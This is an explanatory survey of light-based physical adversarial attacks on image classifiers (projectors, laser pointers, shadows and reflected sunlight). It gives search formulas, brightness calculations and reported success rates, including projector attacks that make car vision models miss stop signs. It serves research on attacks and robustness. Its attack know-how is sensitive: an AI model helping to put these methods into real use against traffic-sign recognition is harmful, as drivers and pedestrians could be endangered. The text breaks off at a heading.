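# Contactless light attacks on image classifiers: laser beams, shadows, reflected sunlight and neon beams

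## What is a light-based attack on an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that labels what a picture shows. It gives each label on its list a confidence score and returns the label with the highest score. A light-based attack changes the light on an object so that a wrong label gets the highest score, while a person can still recognise the object. The attacker does this without touching the object or editing the image file. The light can be changed with a projector, a laser pointer, a piece of card that casts a shadow, a mirror or a coloured lamp.

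These attacks create adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong while a person still recognises them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the change to an image that most increased a network's error, and found changes that people could hardly see. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. The usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, is a pair of panda pictures that look identical, but the network labels only one of them "panda". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that a network's label for a photograph changed when they shifted its pixels by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

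Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks*, set three conditions for an adversarial example. The model must label the original correctly, it must label the altered version wrongly, and people must recognise both versions. A lamp that whites out a whole road sign will make a classifier fail, but it doesn't meet the third condition because drivers can't recognise the sign either.

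### Stickers, and why researchers turned to light

A digital attack edits the stored image, so the attacker needs access to the classifier's input. A physical attack changes the scene that the camera photographs. In an early test, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016, *Adversarial examples in the physical world*) printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. Some of the images still fooled the classifier, but faint changes are often lost in this kind of process. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023, *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*) attribute the loss to two steps that digital attacks skip. The attacker must first make the pattern out of ink or light, which never reproduces it exactly, and a camera must then capture it under varying blur, weather, distance and angle. Physical attacks therefore use bigger changes, which people can usually see.

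Stickers are the standard example, and researchers compare light attacks with them. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, arranged to look like street art. They photographed the sign with a stationary camera from various distances and angles, and their classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph. They then filmed the sign with a phone on a car while driving towards it at up to 20 miles an hour. The classifier labelled 84.8% of the frames they tested, one in every ten, as "Speed Limit 45". However, they had cropped every image by hand. When the cropping was partly random, an average of 70% of images received the intended label, though 90% still received some wrong label.

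To place a sticker, an attacker has to reach the object, which may be a traffic sign on a high pole, as Duan, Mao and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Laser Beam*. Printers also cannot reproduce every colour that a computer calculates, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shadows can be Dangerous*. And because a sticker stays up, anyone may notice it before it fools a classifier. In principle, light avoids these problems. Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, stress that the attacker can choose when the light appears and that it leaves the object unaltered. Duan and colleagues imagine a laser that comes on just before the camera takes its picture. *Adversarial Laser Spot* (2022) notes that no mark stays on the target afterwards.

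The drawback is that people can often see the light. According to *SPAA* (2020), a study of projector attacks, subtle light is generally too weak to fool a classifier after passing through a real projector, scene and camera. In *Optical Adversarial Attack* (2021), Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan ask whether their projected pattern can go unnoticed and reply that "the short answer is no". The smallest change that will fool a classifier depends on the optics as well as on the classifier.

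Each later group claims to have found a less suspicious method. Zhong and colleagues call laser and projector light conspicuous and propose shadows instead. Hu, Shi and Li (2022), in *Adversarial Neon Beam*, object that the card casting the shadow stands so near the sign that it may itself raise suspicion, and propose coloured lamps. Fang and colleagues list the laser, neon and shadow attacks as perceptible. In these papers, "stealthy" mostly means that a passer-by would see the light and think nothing of it. Example photographs alone cannot show whether people would react this way.

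### Five ways to change the light

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RFLA*, divide physical attacks into contact attacks, such as stickers, and contactless ones. The contactless attacks considered here change only the light that falls on the object or passes in front of it, which excludes a translucent sticker on the camera lens. It is most useful to sort these attacks by what they do to the light, because that largely determines where they can work.

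| What happens to the light | Means | What the attacker chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computed pattern adds to it | Projector | The colour of every projected pixel | Gnanasambandam and colleagues |
| A beam adds to it | Laser pointer | Colour, position, angle, width, brightness | Duan and colleagues |
| A coloured spot adds to it | Neon lamp | Colour, centre, radius, brightness | Hu and colleagues |
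| An obstacle removes some of it | Card that casts a shadow | The corners of the shadow | Zhong and colleagues |
| A mirror redirects sunlight | Mirror, coloured plastic sheet, paper cut-out | Shape, colour, position | Wang, Yao and colleagues |

A projector or a laser can only add light, so it cannot darken a white surface, whereas darkening is all a shadow can do. Researchers describe a shadow's depth by the shadow coefficient $k$, the lightness of a surface in shadow divided by its lightness outside the shadow. At $k = 0.5$ the shaded part is half as light as the rest, and the shadow gets fainter as $k$ approaches 1.

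Added light also has to be strong enough to show against the ambient light, meaning all the light on the object that the attacker does not control. A lumen measures the total visible light that a source emits, and a lux is one lumen falling on one square metre. Gnanasambandam and colleagues used a 3,600-lumen projector, which would deliver 3,600 lux if all its light fell evenly on one square metre, but only 900 lux over four square metres. Wang, Yao and colleagues, whose own attack uses sunlight, say that earlier attacks with emitted light worked mainly in the dark because sunlight is so strong.

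### The common recipe

In most of these methods, the attacker photographs the object and describes the planned light by a few numbers. Software adds that light to the photograph and submits the result to the classifier. If the classifier's confidence in the true label drops, the software keeps the new numbers; otherwise it tries others. Once the classifier ranks another label highest, the attacker sets up real light to match. Nichols and Jasper instead ran the search with a real projector and camera, which required projecting and photographing every trial.

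As a formula, the search is

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; f_y\big(x_{adv}(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of numbers that describe the light, and $\Theta$ is the set of values that the attacker's equipment can produce. The original photograph is $x$, and $x_{adv}(\theta)$ is the same photograph with the simulated light added. The true label is $y$, and $f_y$ is the classifier's confidence in that label. Many versions also include a mask, which confines the added light to the target object so that the search cannot alter the background, such as the sky behind a sign.

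The attacker lowers $f_y$ to make the classifier choose a wrong label, but a lower $f_y$ doesn't always do that. Suppose the confidence in "stop sign" falls from 0.95 to 0.40. The attack fails if no other label scores higher than 0.30, because the classifier still gives the right answer, but it succeeds if "yield" scores 0.41.

Digital attacks typically let every pixel vary and limit the size of the total change. The shadow attack varies only six numbers, the coordinates of a triangle's three corners, and the laser attack varies five. Having so few numbers makes it practical to rebuild the result by hand but restricts what the attacker can achieve. Projector attacks are the exception. Gnanasambandam and colleagues compute a whole pattern, and their formula includes a model of how the projector and the scene distort it.

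How an attacker can search for a successful attack depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how each small change to the input would alter the scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the outputs. Each request for the output on a trial image is called a query, and Zhong and colleagues needed dozens or hundreds of queries per image. They used particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly adjusts many candidate solutions based on the best ones found so far. Other groups used different trial-and-error methods.

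Black-box access is still a substantial assumption, because these searches use the model's confidence scores, which a deployed camera system need not reveal. Eykholt and colleagues, who assumed white-box access, argued that an attacker could reverse-engineer a vehicle and obtain a close copy of its model. Light tuned on one network might also fool another, as Szegedy and colleagues' altered images did.

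An attack can also be untargeted, meaning that it seeks any wrong label, or targeted, meaning that it seeks a particular one, such as "Speed Limit 45" for a stop sign. The formula above describes an untargeted attack. A projector can produce enough different patterns for targeted attacks, but Zhong and colleagues found them difficult with shadows because a single dark triangle can be varied in so few ways. The distinction may not matter much to a driver, since missing a stop sign is dangerous whatever the wrong label is.

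### From one photograph to many

Light that works on one photograph may fail when the camera moves a metre to the left. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Their idea was to optimise the average result over many randomly altered versions of the image. For light attacks the formula becomes

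$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[f_y\big(t(x_{adv}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

where $t$ is one random alteration, $T$ is the collection from which the software draws it, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. Zhong and colleagues let $T$ include lower resolution, changes of brightness and perspective, motion blur and random values of $k$. They averaged over ten altered copies plus the original, so each candidate shadow cost eleven evaluations of the model. Duan and colleagues used random alterations a little differently. Nobody can hold a laser pointer at exactly the calculated angle, so they ran the search on a batch of altered images to find a range of angles that would do.

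Athalye and colleagues used EOT to optimise the surface pattern of a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" 82 times and a turtle only twice. Robustness to a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object, and it extends only to conditions that resemble those in $T$. Eykholt and colleagues added real photographs of signs to their own collection because they suspected that software alterations would miss some physical effects.

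### How researchers score an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test images or video frames that the attack causes the classifier to get wrong. Classifiers also make mistakes without an attack, and these need to be excluded. Nichols and Jasper found that their classifier's scores for toy figures varied widely with position and orientation before they added any light. To exclude such errors, Eykholt and colleagues counted a success only if the classifier labelled the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle.

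Papers also differ in which images they count when calculating success rates. Duan and colleagues counted only images that the model had originally labelled correctly, whereas Zhong and colleagues counted all the images in their test set after removing very dark ones. A gap of a few percentage points between two papers therefore means little. The gap between digital and physical tests deserves more attention. Digital tests add simulated light to stored images, usually a thousand or more, while physical tests photograph real light on real objects and tend to involve only a handful of them.

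Three datasets supply most of the digital tests:

- ImageNet is a large collection of photographs of animals, objects and scenes. Duan and colleagues and Hu and colleagues each drew 1,000 images from it, all of which the network ResNet50 had labelled correctly.
- LISA contains 47 classes of US traffic sign. Some classes have few examples, so Eykholt and colleagues used only the 17 most common and Zhong and colleagues the top 16.
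- GTSRB contains 43 classes of German traffic sign. Eykholt and colleagues replaced its stop signs with US ones, because they had no German sign for their physical tests.

The sign classifiers in these studies are small. Eykholt and colleagues' LISA network has three convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and one more layer that combines the results. It labelled 91% of ordinary test images correctly.

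### From projectors to vision-language models

In 2018, Nichols and Jasper projected a single square onto a printed picture and toy figures to attack a classifier. *SPAA* followed in 2020 with a neural network that imitates the path from projector to camera, and Gnanasambandam and colleagues published their own model of that path in 2021. In the same year, Duan and colleagues replaced the projector with a laser pointer. Attacks using shadows, neon beams and laser spots appeared in 2022, and attacks using reflected sunlight in 2023. Later work targeted vision-language models, which relate pictures to text and can write captions or answer questions. *Light as Deception* (2025) attacked them by relighting images in software. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a flashlight, coloured plastic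 and a cut-out triangle in real scenes, in what they describe as the first physical attack on such models.

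## How does projected light change what a camera records?

A projector can change an object's colour only indirectly. Its light mixes with the ambient light, the surface absorbs part of the mixture and reflects the rest, and the camera converts the light it receives into pixel values according to its settings. A pattern that fools a classifier when edited into a stored photograph may therefore fail when projected onto the real object. Gnanasambandam and colleagues describe the path from projector to photograph in one short equation, which also explains why some objects are much harder to attack than others.

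### From projector to photograph

For a given point on the object, the computer sends the projector three numbers between 0 (off) and 1 (full strength), one each for red, green and blue. Together they make up $f$. A small increase in one of these numbers adds more light near the top of the range than near the bottom. The function $\mathcal{M}$ describes this response, so the light that leaves the projector is $\mathcal{M}(f)$.

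What comes back from the surface depends on its colour. Red paint reflects most of the red light and absorbs most of the green and blue. The camera's colour sensors also overlap, so some projected green light raises the red reading. The matrix $V$, a 3 × 3 table of numbers, records how strongly each projected colour raises each reading in the photograph. Ambient light adds a further amount, $b$. The recorded colour $g$ is therefore

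$$g = V\,\mathcal{M}(f) + b$$

$V$ and $b$ vary from point to point on the object, whereas $\mathcal{M}$ belongs to the projector and is the same everywhere.

As an invented example, suppose ambient light alone gives a stop sign's red paint readings of 0.40 for red, 0.05 for green and 0.05 for blue, where 1 is the most the camera can record. Suppose also that projecting full-strength red light raises the red reading by 0.50, but projecting full-strength green or blue light raises its own reading by only 0.05. Full-strength blue light then changes the paint's readings from (0.40, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.40, 0.05, 0.10), which is still red. On the white lettering, where each colour might raise its own reading by 0.50, the same blue light changes the readings from (0.40, 0.40, 0.40) to (0.40, 0.40, 0.90), a clear blue.

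In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) found this pattern when they projected colours onto a real stop sign. The white parts took on blue tones, while the red parts only changed to other shades of red. The paint doesn't limit a sticker's colour in this way because the sticker covers it.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues estimated $V$, $\mathcal{M}$ and $b$ from six photographs of the object under known projections. They could then solve the equation for the projection that would produce a desired photograph. To test whether the point-by-point correction mattered, they projected patterns onto a book and tried to make the classifier VGG-16 give it each of 15 wrong labels. They succeeded with 10, compared with 3 for an earlier method that applied a single colour correction to the whole scene.

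### Why the attack starts from plain grey light

A projector can only add light, so $g$ never falls below $b$. This makes digital attacks hard to reproduce with a projector, because they usually lower some pixel values and raise others.

The way round it is to light the whole object evenly at a middling level, $f_0$, and treat the result as the new starting photograph. Sending less light than $f_0$ to a point then makes it darker than this new baseline, though still no darker than $b$. In their stop-sign experiment, Gnanasambandam and colleagues set the level at 140 on the projector's scale of 0 to 255. If $\delta$ is the change to the projected pattern, the attacker can produce only the following changes in the photograph:

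$$\Omega = \big\{\, V\mathcal{M}(f_0+\delta) - V\mathcal{M}(f_0) \;:\; 0 \le f_0+\delta \le 1 \,\big\}$$

The search runs an ordinary digital attack one step at a time. After each step, the software converts the desired photograph into a projection, limits the projection's values to the range 0 to 1, and calculates the photograph that the corrected projection would give. Without this correction, the attack required colours that the projector could not produce.

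The grey baseline affects claims that an attack is hard to see. *SPAA* and several later papers measure visibility as the difference between the object under the attack pattern and the same object under plain grey projection. A passer-by would compare the object with its ordinary appearance and might see the projector come on, so a low visibility score covers only part of what a person could notice.

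Plain light may also account for some of an attack's effect. According to Gnanasambandam and colleagues, most classifiers withstand a uniform increase in brightness, but Nichols and Jasper had found otherwise in some of their 2018 tests. They projected a 32 × 32 pixel grid and searched for the position and colour of one altered pixel that would most reduce the classifier's confidence. On a printed picture of a horse, confidence in "horse" fell from 98% to 22%. On a yellow toy car, confidence in "automobile" fell from 89% to 43%, and the classifier chose "truck" instead.

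They then repeated the work with ten toy figures and added controls. Plain white light cut the average confidence in "airplane" from 100% to 15%. A randomly placed pixel cut it to 11% and the optimised one to 13%, so the search did no better than chance. Confidence stayed at about 100% throughout for four of the ten figures, including a red toy car that replaced the yellow one. The tests showed that projected light could disrupt a small classifier, but they did not show that the choice of pattern mattered much for most of the affected figures.

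### Surfaces that leave little room

A camera cannot record a value above its maximum. If ambient light already gives a red reading of 0.95, projected red light can raise it by only 0.05, however strong the projector. Gnanasambandam and colleagues give a bright red shirt as an example of an object that is difficult to attack for this reason. An apple is difficult because it is shiny. For such objects, many different projections produce nearly the same photograph, and $\Omega$ is small. Fabric and rough surfaces respond to the projected colours, so projection can change their appearance in the photograph more.

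Their main experiment bears this out. They tried to make a cardigan, a basketball, a mug and a teddy bear look like each of four other things to two classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with two ways of limiting the size of the change. This made 64 targeted attacks, of which 31 (48%) succeeded:

| Object | Successful attacks out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Cardigan | 16 |
| Basketball | 8 |
| Mug | 4 |
| Teddy bear | 3 |

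The choice of classifier made much less difference, with 17 successes out of 32 against VGG-16 and 14 out of 32 against ResNet-50. Four objects are too few to estimate how often the method would work in general, but the range from 3 to 16 successes shows that the average success rate depends heavily on the choice of objects.

The stop sign test took place outdoors with a real metal sign and a classifier trained on GTSRB, which labelled the sign "Speed 30". In a further test with the label "Speed limit 60", the pattern still worked after the camera moved 30 degrees around the sign, but failed when the camera zoomed out a long way. These were white-box attacks.

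The equation also explains why they concluded that the pattern cannot go unnoticed. In a digital attack, the necessary change depends only on how close the image lies to the boundary between two labels. A projected change must also be large enough to survive blur, imperfect focus and absorption by the surface. The necessary strength also depends on the target label. A faint pattern was enough to get the book classified as a "comic book", but "pretzel" needed a stronger one. Both patterns were visible.

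### A neural network in place of the equation

*SPAA*, by Huang and Ling, replaces the equation with a neural network. For each scene, they projected 500 images, photographed the results in about three minutes, and trained the network to predict each photograph from the projected image. They also projected checkerboard patterns to map which parts of the scene the projector's light reached directly, and gave the network this map so that it could account for objects that block the light. They could then use the network's gradients to search for an attack pattern, without projecting anything more until the final test.

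The software strengthens the attack while the classifier's confidence in the wrong label is below 90% or the change is smaller than a set size. Otherwise it makes the pattern fainter. Raising the set size gives a stronger but more visible attack. Across 13 scenes and three classifiers, the weakest setting achieved the chosen wrong label in 42% to 73% of trials, depending on the classifier, and the strongest setting in 77% to 98%. Between these settings, the average colour difference rose from about 2.7 to 4.7 on a scale designed to match human vision.

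Huang and Ling also tried Nichols and Jasper's method on the same scenes. It never produced the chosen label, even after they enlarged the single projected pixel to a 41 × 41 block. A plain coloured square can weaken the evidence for the correct label, but it contains too little detail to resemble another object. The main limitation Huang and Ling report for their own method is its sensitivity to ambient light.

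### How bright must the projector be?

Projected light raises a surface's illumination by a smaller proportion when ambient light is brighter, as figures from Lovisotto and colleagues show. A typical office projector emits 2,000 lumens, which adds 2,000 lux if the light covers one square metre evenly. An office has about 500 lux of ambient light, so the lit area receives 2,500 lux, 5 times as much as its surroundings. On a sunny day with 18,000 lux, it receives 20,000 lux, only 1.11 times as much.

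In general, if the projector emits $\Phi$ lumens over an area of $A$ square metres and the ambient light is $E$ lux, the ratio is

$$C = \frac{E + \Phi/A}{E} = 1 + \frac{\Phi}{A\,E}$$

The size of the lit area therefore matters as much as the power of the projector:

| Lit area | Light added by 2,000 lumens | Ratio in an office (500 lux) | Ratio in sunshine (18,000 lux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 m² (a square of 60 cm) | 5,556 lux | 12.1 | 1.31 |
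| 1 m² | 2,000 lux | 5.0 | 1.11 |
| 4 m² | 500 lux | 2.0 | 1.03 |

These figures assume that all the light falls on the target, which rarely happens. Lovisotto and colleagues measured about 2,200 lumens from their projector but only about 800 lux on a 60-centimetre-wide stop sign two metres away. The beam must have covered about 2.75 square metres, so roughly a ninth of the light reached the sign. Moving a projector twice as far away doubles the width and height of its picture, which cuts the lux to a quarter.

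### What the camera does with the extra light

The ratio between lit and unlit areas does not pass unchanged into the photograph. Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, a recent projector attack, model the camera's last steps as

$$I = \mathrm{clamp}\Big(\big(L_{out} + L_{amb}\big)^{1/\gamma},\, 0,\, 1\Big)$$

where $L_{out}$ is the reflected projector light, $L_{amb}$ is the ambient contribution and "clamp" cuts off values outside the range from 0 to 1. The exponent compresses bright tones. With a typical $\gamma$ of 2.2, the sunny-day ratio of 1.11 shrinks to 1.05, so a pixel with a value of 128 out of 255 would rise only to about 134. The office ratio of 5 shrinks to about 2.1, still enough to take a pixel from 100 to about 208.

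Automatic exposure also weakens the attack in brighter surroundings, because the camera collects light for a shorter time. The webcam that Lovisotto and colleagues used to measure colours exposed each frame for 33 milliseconds at 120 lux but only 9 milliseconds at 600 lux. The projector delivered the same light in both cases, so at the same sensor sensitivity the camera would have recorded only 27% as much of it in the brighter room. The shorter exposure shrinks every entry of $V$, so background light matters even though the ambient term $b$ cancels out of the definition of $\Omega$.

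Exposure scales the projector's light and the ambient light equally, so their ratio stays the same, but it determines which parts of the picture reach the maximum brightness the camera can record. If the lit sign fills only a small part of a dark scene, the camera may set its exposure for the surroundings and record the sign as a featureless bright patch. If the projection fills most of the frame, the camera may shorten the exposure and darken everything else.

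Gnanasambandam and colleagues tested overexposure by changing the ISO setting, which controls how strongly the camera amplifies the light it collects. A pattern computed at ISO 800 still worked at 200, 400 and 1600. It failed at 3200, where many pixels had reached their maximum value.

The camera also takes time to adjust. When Lovisotto and colleagues projected a new colour, the recorded colour took several frames to settle. Nichols and Jasper noted that their camera shifted its colour balance in response to the projected light. A briefly projected pattern might therefore look different in the first few frames than it did during calibration.

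### SLAP: a stop sign under five levels of light

Lovisotto and colleagues presented SLAP ("short-lived adversarial perturbations") at the USENIX Security conference. They aimed to stop a car's camera system from recognising a stop sign. Of these early projector studies, theirs has by far the most thorough test of how ambient light affects success.

They first measured which colours they could produce on the sign. They projected all 27 combinations of three levels each of red, green and blue, and filmed the results. They paused between colours so that the camera could readjust, and took the median of ten frames to remove sensor noise. They then trained a small neural network to predict the recorded colour from the sign's own colour and the projected one. Filming took less than two minutes, and the predictions were within about 1% per colour channel. Unlike Gnanasambandam and colleagues' equation,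 this model groups together all points of the same colour, which suits a flat sign with two colours better than a patterned or curved object.

The attack pattern was a grid of 25 × 25 coloured cells. The optimisation used expectation over transformation, with randomly generated pictures of the sign against different roads. The sign's apparent size, brightness and rotation varied between pictures, as did the viewing angle, by up to 30 degrees. The optimisation also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring cells, since a camera would blur them.

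They attacked four models, with access to the weights of each. YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN are object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object they find in a whole scene. LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN are the sign classifiers from Eykholt and colleagues' sticker study, which take a picture already cropped to the sign. An attack succeeded on a video frame if the model did not report a stop sign.

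The main tests took place in a lecture theatre, with the projector two metres from the sign. The researchers filmed with a phone from 1 to 12 metres away, at up to 30 degrees to either side. They used at least 3,438 frames for each combination of model and light level. The table shows the share of frames in which each model missed the sign. The ratio in the third column is based on 800 lux of white projected light, and most of the coloured pattern would have been dimmer than that.

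| Ambient light | Exposure | Lit-to-unlit ratio | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 33 ms | 7.7 | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 180 lux | 25 ms | 5.4 | 99.9% | 91.0% | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| 300 lux | 18 ms | 3.7 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 440 lux | 12 ms | 2.8 | 49.5% | 3.3% | 43.7% | 97.4% |
| 600 lux | 9 ms | 2.3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

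Another table in the same paper gives somewhat higher rates for the two sign classifiers in bright light, such as 69% instead of 57.5% for LISA-CNN at 600 lux, but the trend is the same.

In dim light the attack worked at nearly every distance and angle, although Mask R-CNN resisted it better at close range. At 600 lux, projected white light still made the sign more than twice as bright, yet three of the four models recognised it in most frames. A successful attack therefore needs a wide range of colours as well as visible light. In sunshine of 18,000 lux, the same projector would make the sign only 1.04 times as bright. To make it 7.7 times as bright, as it did at 120 lux, the projector would have to put 120,000 lux on the sign, 150 times what it delivered.

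The models also differed greatly under the same light. Lovisotto and colleagues noticed that Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, or from a faint reflection in a window. A projection changes the colours inside the sign but leaves the outline intact. But Mask R-CNN took up to 300 milliseconds per image, compared with 22 for YOLOv3. LISA-CNN, the most vulnerable of the four, missed a few signs even with the projector off.

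### Outdoors, from a moving car

In a road test, the researchers mounted the sign two metres high on a private road and drove towards it at 10 to 15 kilometres an hour, shortly before sunset. They filmed in ambient light of 450, 280, 190 and 120 lux. At 120 lux, they reused the patterns computed indoors for that level. With these patterns, between 18 and 7 metres from the sign, both sign classifiers missed it in every frame and the two detectors missed it in more than 77% of frames. An attacker might therefore prepare patterns in advance for several light levels.

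The car's dipped headlights made little difference. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) cites a vehicle regulation that limits headlights to about 22 lux on a sign two metres high and nine metres away. The projector's 800 lux is much brighter. Lovisotto and colleagues did not test full-beam headlights, which they expected to weaken the attack.

They estimated that 800 lux of projected light was enough for consistent success at 120 lux of ambient light, and calculated that stronger projectors could deliver it from 7.5 or 13 metres away. They judged the attack feasible when ambient light is below about 400 lux, which they describe as the level at sunrise or sunset on a clear day. An overcast sky at the same hours gives about 40 lux.

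### Do the patterns work on other models?

An attacker without access to a car's model would have to tune the pattern on a different one. Lovisotto and colleagues tested whether such patterns still work by running the filmed frames through all the other models. At 120 lux, patterns tuned on Mask R-CNN made YOLOv3 miss the sign in 98.7% of frames, while those tuned on YOLOv3 made Mask R-CNN miss it in 73.4%. At 300 lux, the figures fell to 32.0% and 3.6%. Patterns tuned on either detector had almost no effect on GTSRB-CNN at 120 lux.

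They also submitted frames to Google Vision, a commercial image-recognition service whose weights they did not have. At 120 lux, it missed the sign in every frame when the pattern was generated using either detector, and in more than 70% of frames when it was generated using a sign classifier. At 600 lux, it missed the sign in 16% to 24% of frames. They used only frames filmed within six metres, because the service missed most signs beyond that distance even without an attack. The projection may therefore not have caused some of the misses in brighter light.

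The transfer figures also cast doubt on part of the main results. At 440 lux, GTSRB-CNN missed the sign in 43.7% of frames under its own pattern, but also in 40.3% under the pattern for YOLOv3 and 41.1% under the pattern for Mask R-CNN. Since patterns designed for other models did almost as well, the tuning probably contributed little at this light level. Many of these errors may have come from the floodlight used to raise the ambient light, or from the projection's general brightness. At 120 lux the tuning clearly mattered, since GTSRB-CNN missed the sign in 99.9% of frames under its own pattern and in none under either of the other two.

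Retraining made an even larger difference. Lovisotto and colleagues trained new copies of both sign classifiers from scratch, without adversarial examples. The copies recognised the sign in almost every frame, whatever the projected pattern or ambient light. Nobody had tuned a pattern on these copies, so a direct attack might still work. But the result shows that an attacker needs more than a network of the same type as the target to make a pattern that works, and it suggests that the original classifiers were unusually fragile.

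### Recent work: several classifiers and unfamiliar viewpoints

Since 2025, researchers have tried to make one projection work on several classifiers and from several camera positions. *CAPAA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combined the gradients of three classifiers in a single search. It also concentrated the pattern on the parts of the object that most influenced the classifiers' decisions, because a pattern on the background may drop out of view when the camera moves. Across ten objects and seven camera settings, its untargeted attack succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 65% for *SPAA*, even though *SPAA* could use a separate pattern for each classifier.

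Tuning on several models at once helped mainly against those same models. On four newer networks not used in the tuning, Li and colleagues achieved between 29% and 58%, only two to four percentage points more than *SPAA* on each.

Han, Deng and Huang tackled the problem of viewpoint. They photographed each scene from 18 positions and built a three-dimensional model of it, which predicts how a projected pattern will look from any angle. The search then minimised the average score for the true label over all 18 views, much as in expectation over transformation. They tested the resulting pattern from 20 new positions in each of five scenes:

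| Method | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| *SPAA* | 58.3% | 7.2% |
| Li and colleagues | 56.9% | 18.8% |
| Han and colleagues | 74.9% | 32.0% |

Li and colleagues' method scored 25 percentage points lower here than in its own paper, which used different scenes, classifiers and camera positions. To test directly whether extra views help, Han and colleagues built three more scenes and varied the number of views in the search. Untargeted success rose from 51% with one view to 91% with 18. These are still short-range results. In the one scene whose camera positions they list, every test camera was 63 to 75 centimetres from the object.

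Other groups have applied similar models to face recognition. In *ProjAttacker* (2025), Liu, Wei and colleagues project patterns onto a person's face. According to *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, their method models how projected light, skin and ambient light interact, and uses another network to imitate the camera's image processing. *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector* (2025) reports that scores in attacks on face recognition were on average only 14% lower physically than digitally. Better models of the equipment have thus narrowed the gap between digital and physical attacks, at least under the conditions these groups tested.

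The newest work still has the limits of earlier methods. Han and colleagues' method has difficulty with dark objects, such as a brown and black basketball, because they reflect too little of the projected light for the software to reconstruct them accurately. It also takes about 15 minutes to model a scene and another 30 to 45 minutes to compute a pattern, during which the object must stay still. Even a slight movement can misalign the projection and force the researchers to start again.

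## How does a laser beam mislead a classifier?

A projector spreads its light over a whole sign, so strong ambient light easily washes the pattern out. A laser pointer emits far less light but concentrates it in a beam a few millimetres wide. However, the attacker has almost no control over the pattern, because one pointer can make only a line or a spot of a single colour. Duan and colleagues found that a simulated line is usually enough to fool an ImageNet classifier. Whether a camera can record such a line in a real scene depends on the laser, the air and the background.

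### A beam described by five numbers

Duan and colleagues treat the beam as a straight coloured stripe across the picture. Five numbers describe it:

- the wavelength $\lambda$, from 380 to 750 nanometres, which sets the colour
- the angle $r$
- the intercept $b$, which is the height at which the stripe meets the picture's left edge
- the width $w$, in pixels
- the intensity $\alpha$

The centre of the stripe follows the line $v = \tan(r)\,u + b$, where $u$ and $v$ are a pixel's horizontal and vertical positions. The software measures each pixel's distance $d$ from this line and calculates the colour to add there:

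$$l_\theta(u,v) = \begin{cases} \tau(\lambda) & \text{if } d \le w/2 \\ \sqrt{w}\;\tau(\lambda)/d^2 & \text{if } w/2 < d \le 5w \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function $\tau$ converts a wavelength into red, green and blue values. Pixels inside the stripe receive the full colour, and pixels just outside it receive a glow that fades with the square of the distance. For a stripe 20 pixels wide, the glow starts at only about 4% of the full colour, so the stripe has a hard edge. The formula leaves out $\alpha$, which Duan and colleagues fixed at 1 when they tested the other settings. They left its optimisation to later work, so their searches probably varied only four numbers.

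The software then adds this layer to the photograph and clips any value above 1 to 1. Suppose a pure green beam, (0, 1, 0), crosses a grey road with pixel values of (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). The sum is (0.6, 1.6, 0.6), which clips to (0.6, 1, 0.6), a light green. The same beam changes nothing on a white cloud, where every value is already 1.

Unlike the projector equation, this sum ignores the object's colour. That is reasonable for light that reaches the camera from the air in front of the object. The sum is less accurate for a laser that hits the object itself, since red paint, for example, absorbs most green light.

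### Greedy search with random restarts

This black-box search begins with a random beam. At each step, the software picks one of the beam's parameters, such as its angle, tries raising or lowering it by a random amount, and keeps any change that lowers the classifier's confidence in the true label. The search stops when a wrong label gets the highest confidence, or after a set number of steps.

This kind of search is called greedy because it accepts only changes that bring an immediate improvement. It can therefore get stuck. For example, if the beam crosses the background just above a banana, every small shift might raise the confidence slightly, even though a beam across the middle of the fruit would fool the classifier.

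Duan and colleagues' remedy was to start again from a new random beam. They tested the method against ResNet50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Random starts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72.8% |
| 50 | 89.6% |
| 100 | 92.2% |
| 200 | 95.1% |

With 200 starts, the attack needed 834 queries on average. The first 49 restarts raised the success rate by 16.8 percentage points, and the next 150 by only 5.5. In the published pseudocode, the lowest confidence found so far carries over from one start to the next, so the search builds on a new beam only if that beam lowers the confidence further than any earlier one. Many restarts therefore amount to trying random beams. This is often enough, since even one fixed beam with no search led to wrong labels for up to 59% of images.

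### Real beams, indoors and outdoors

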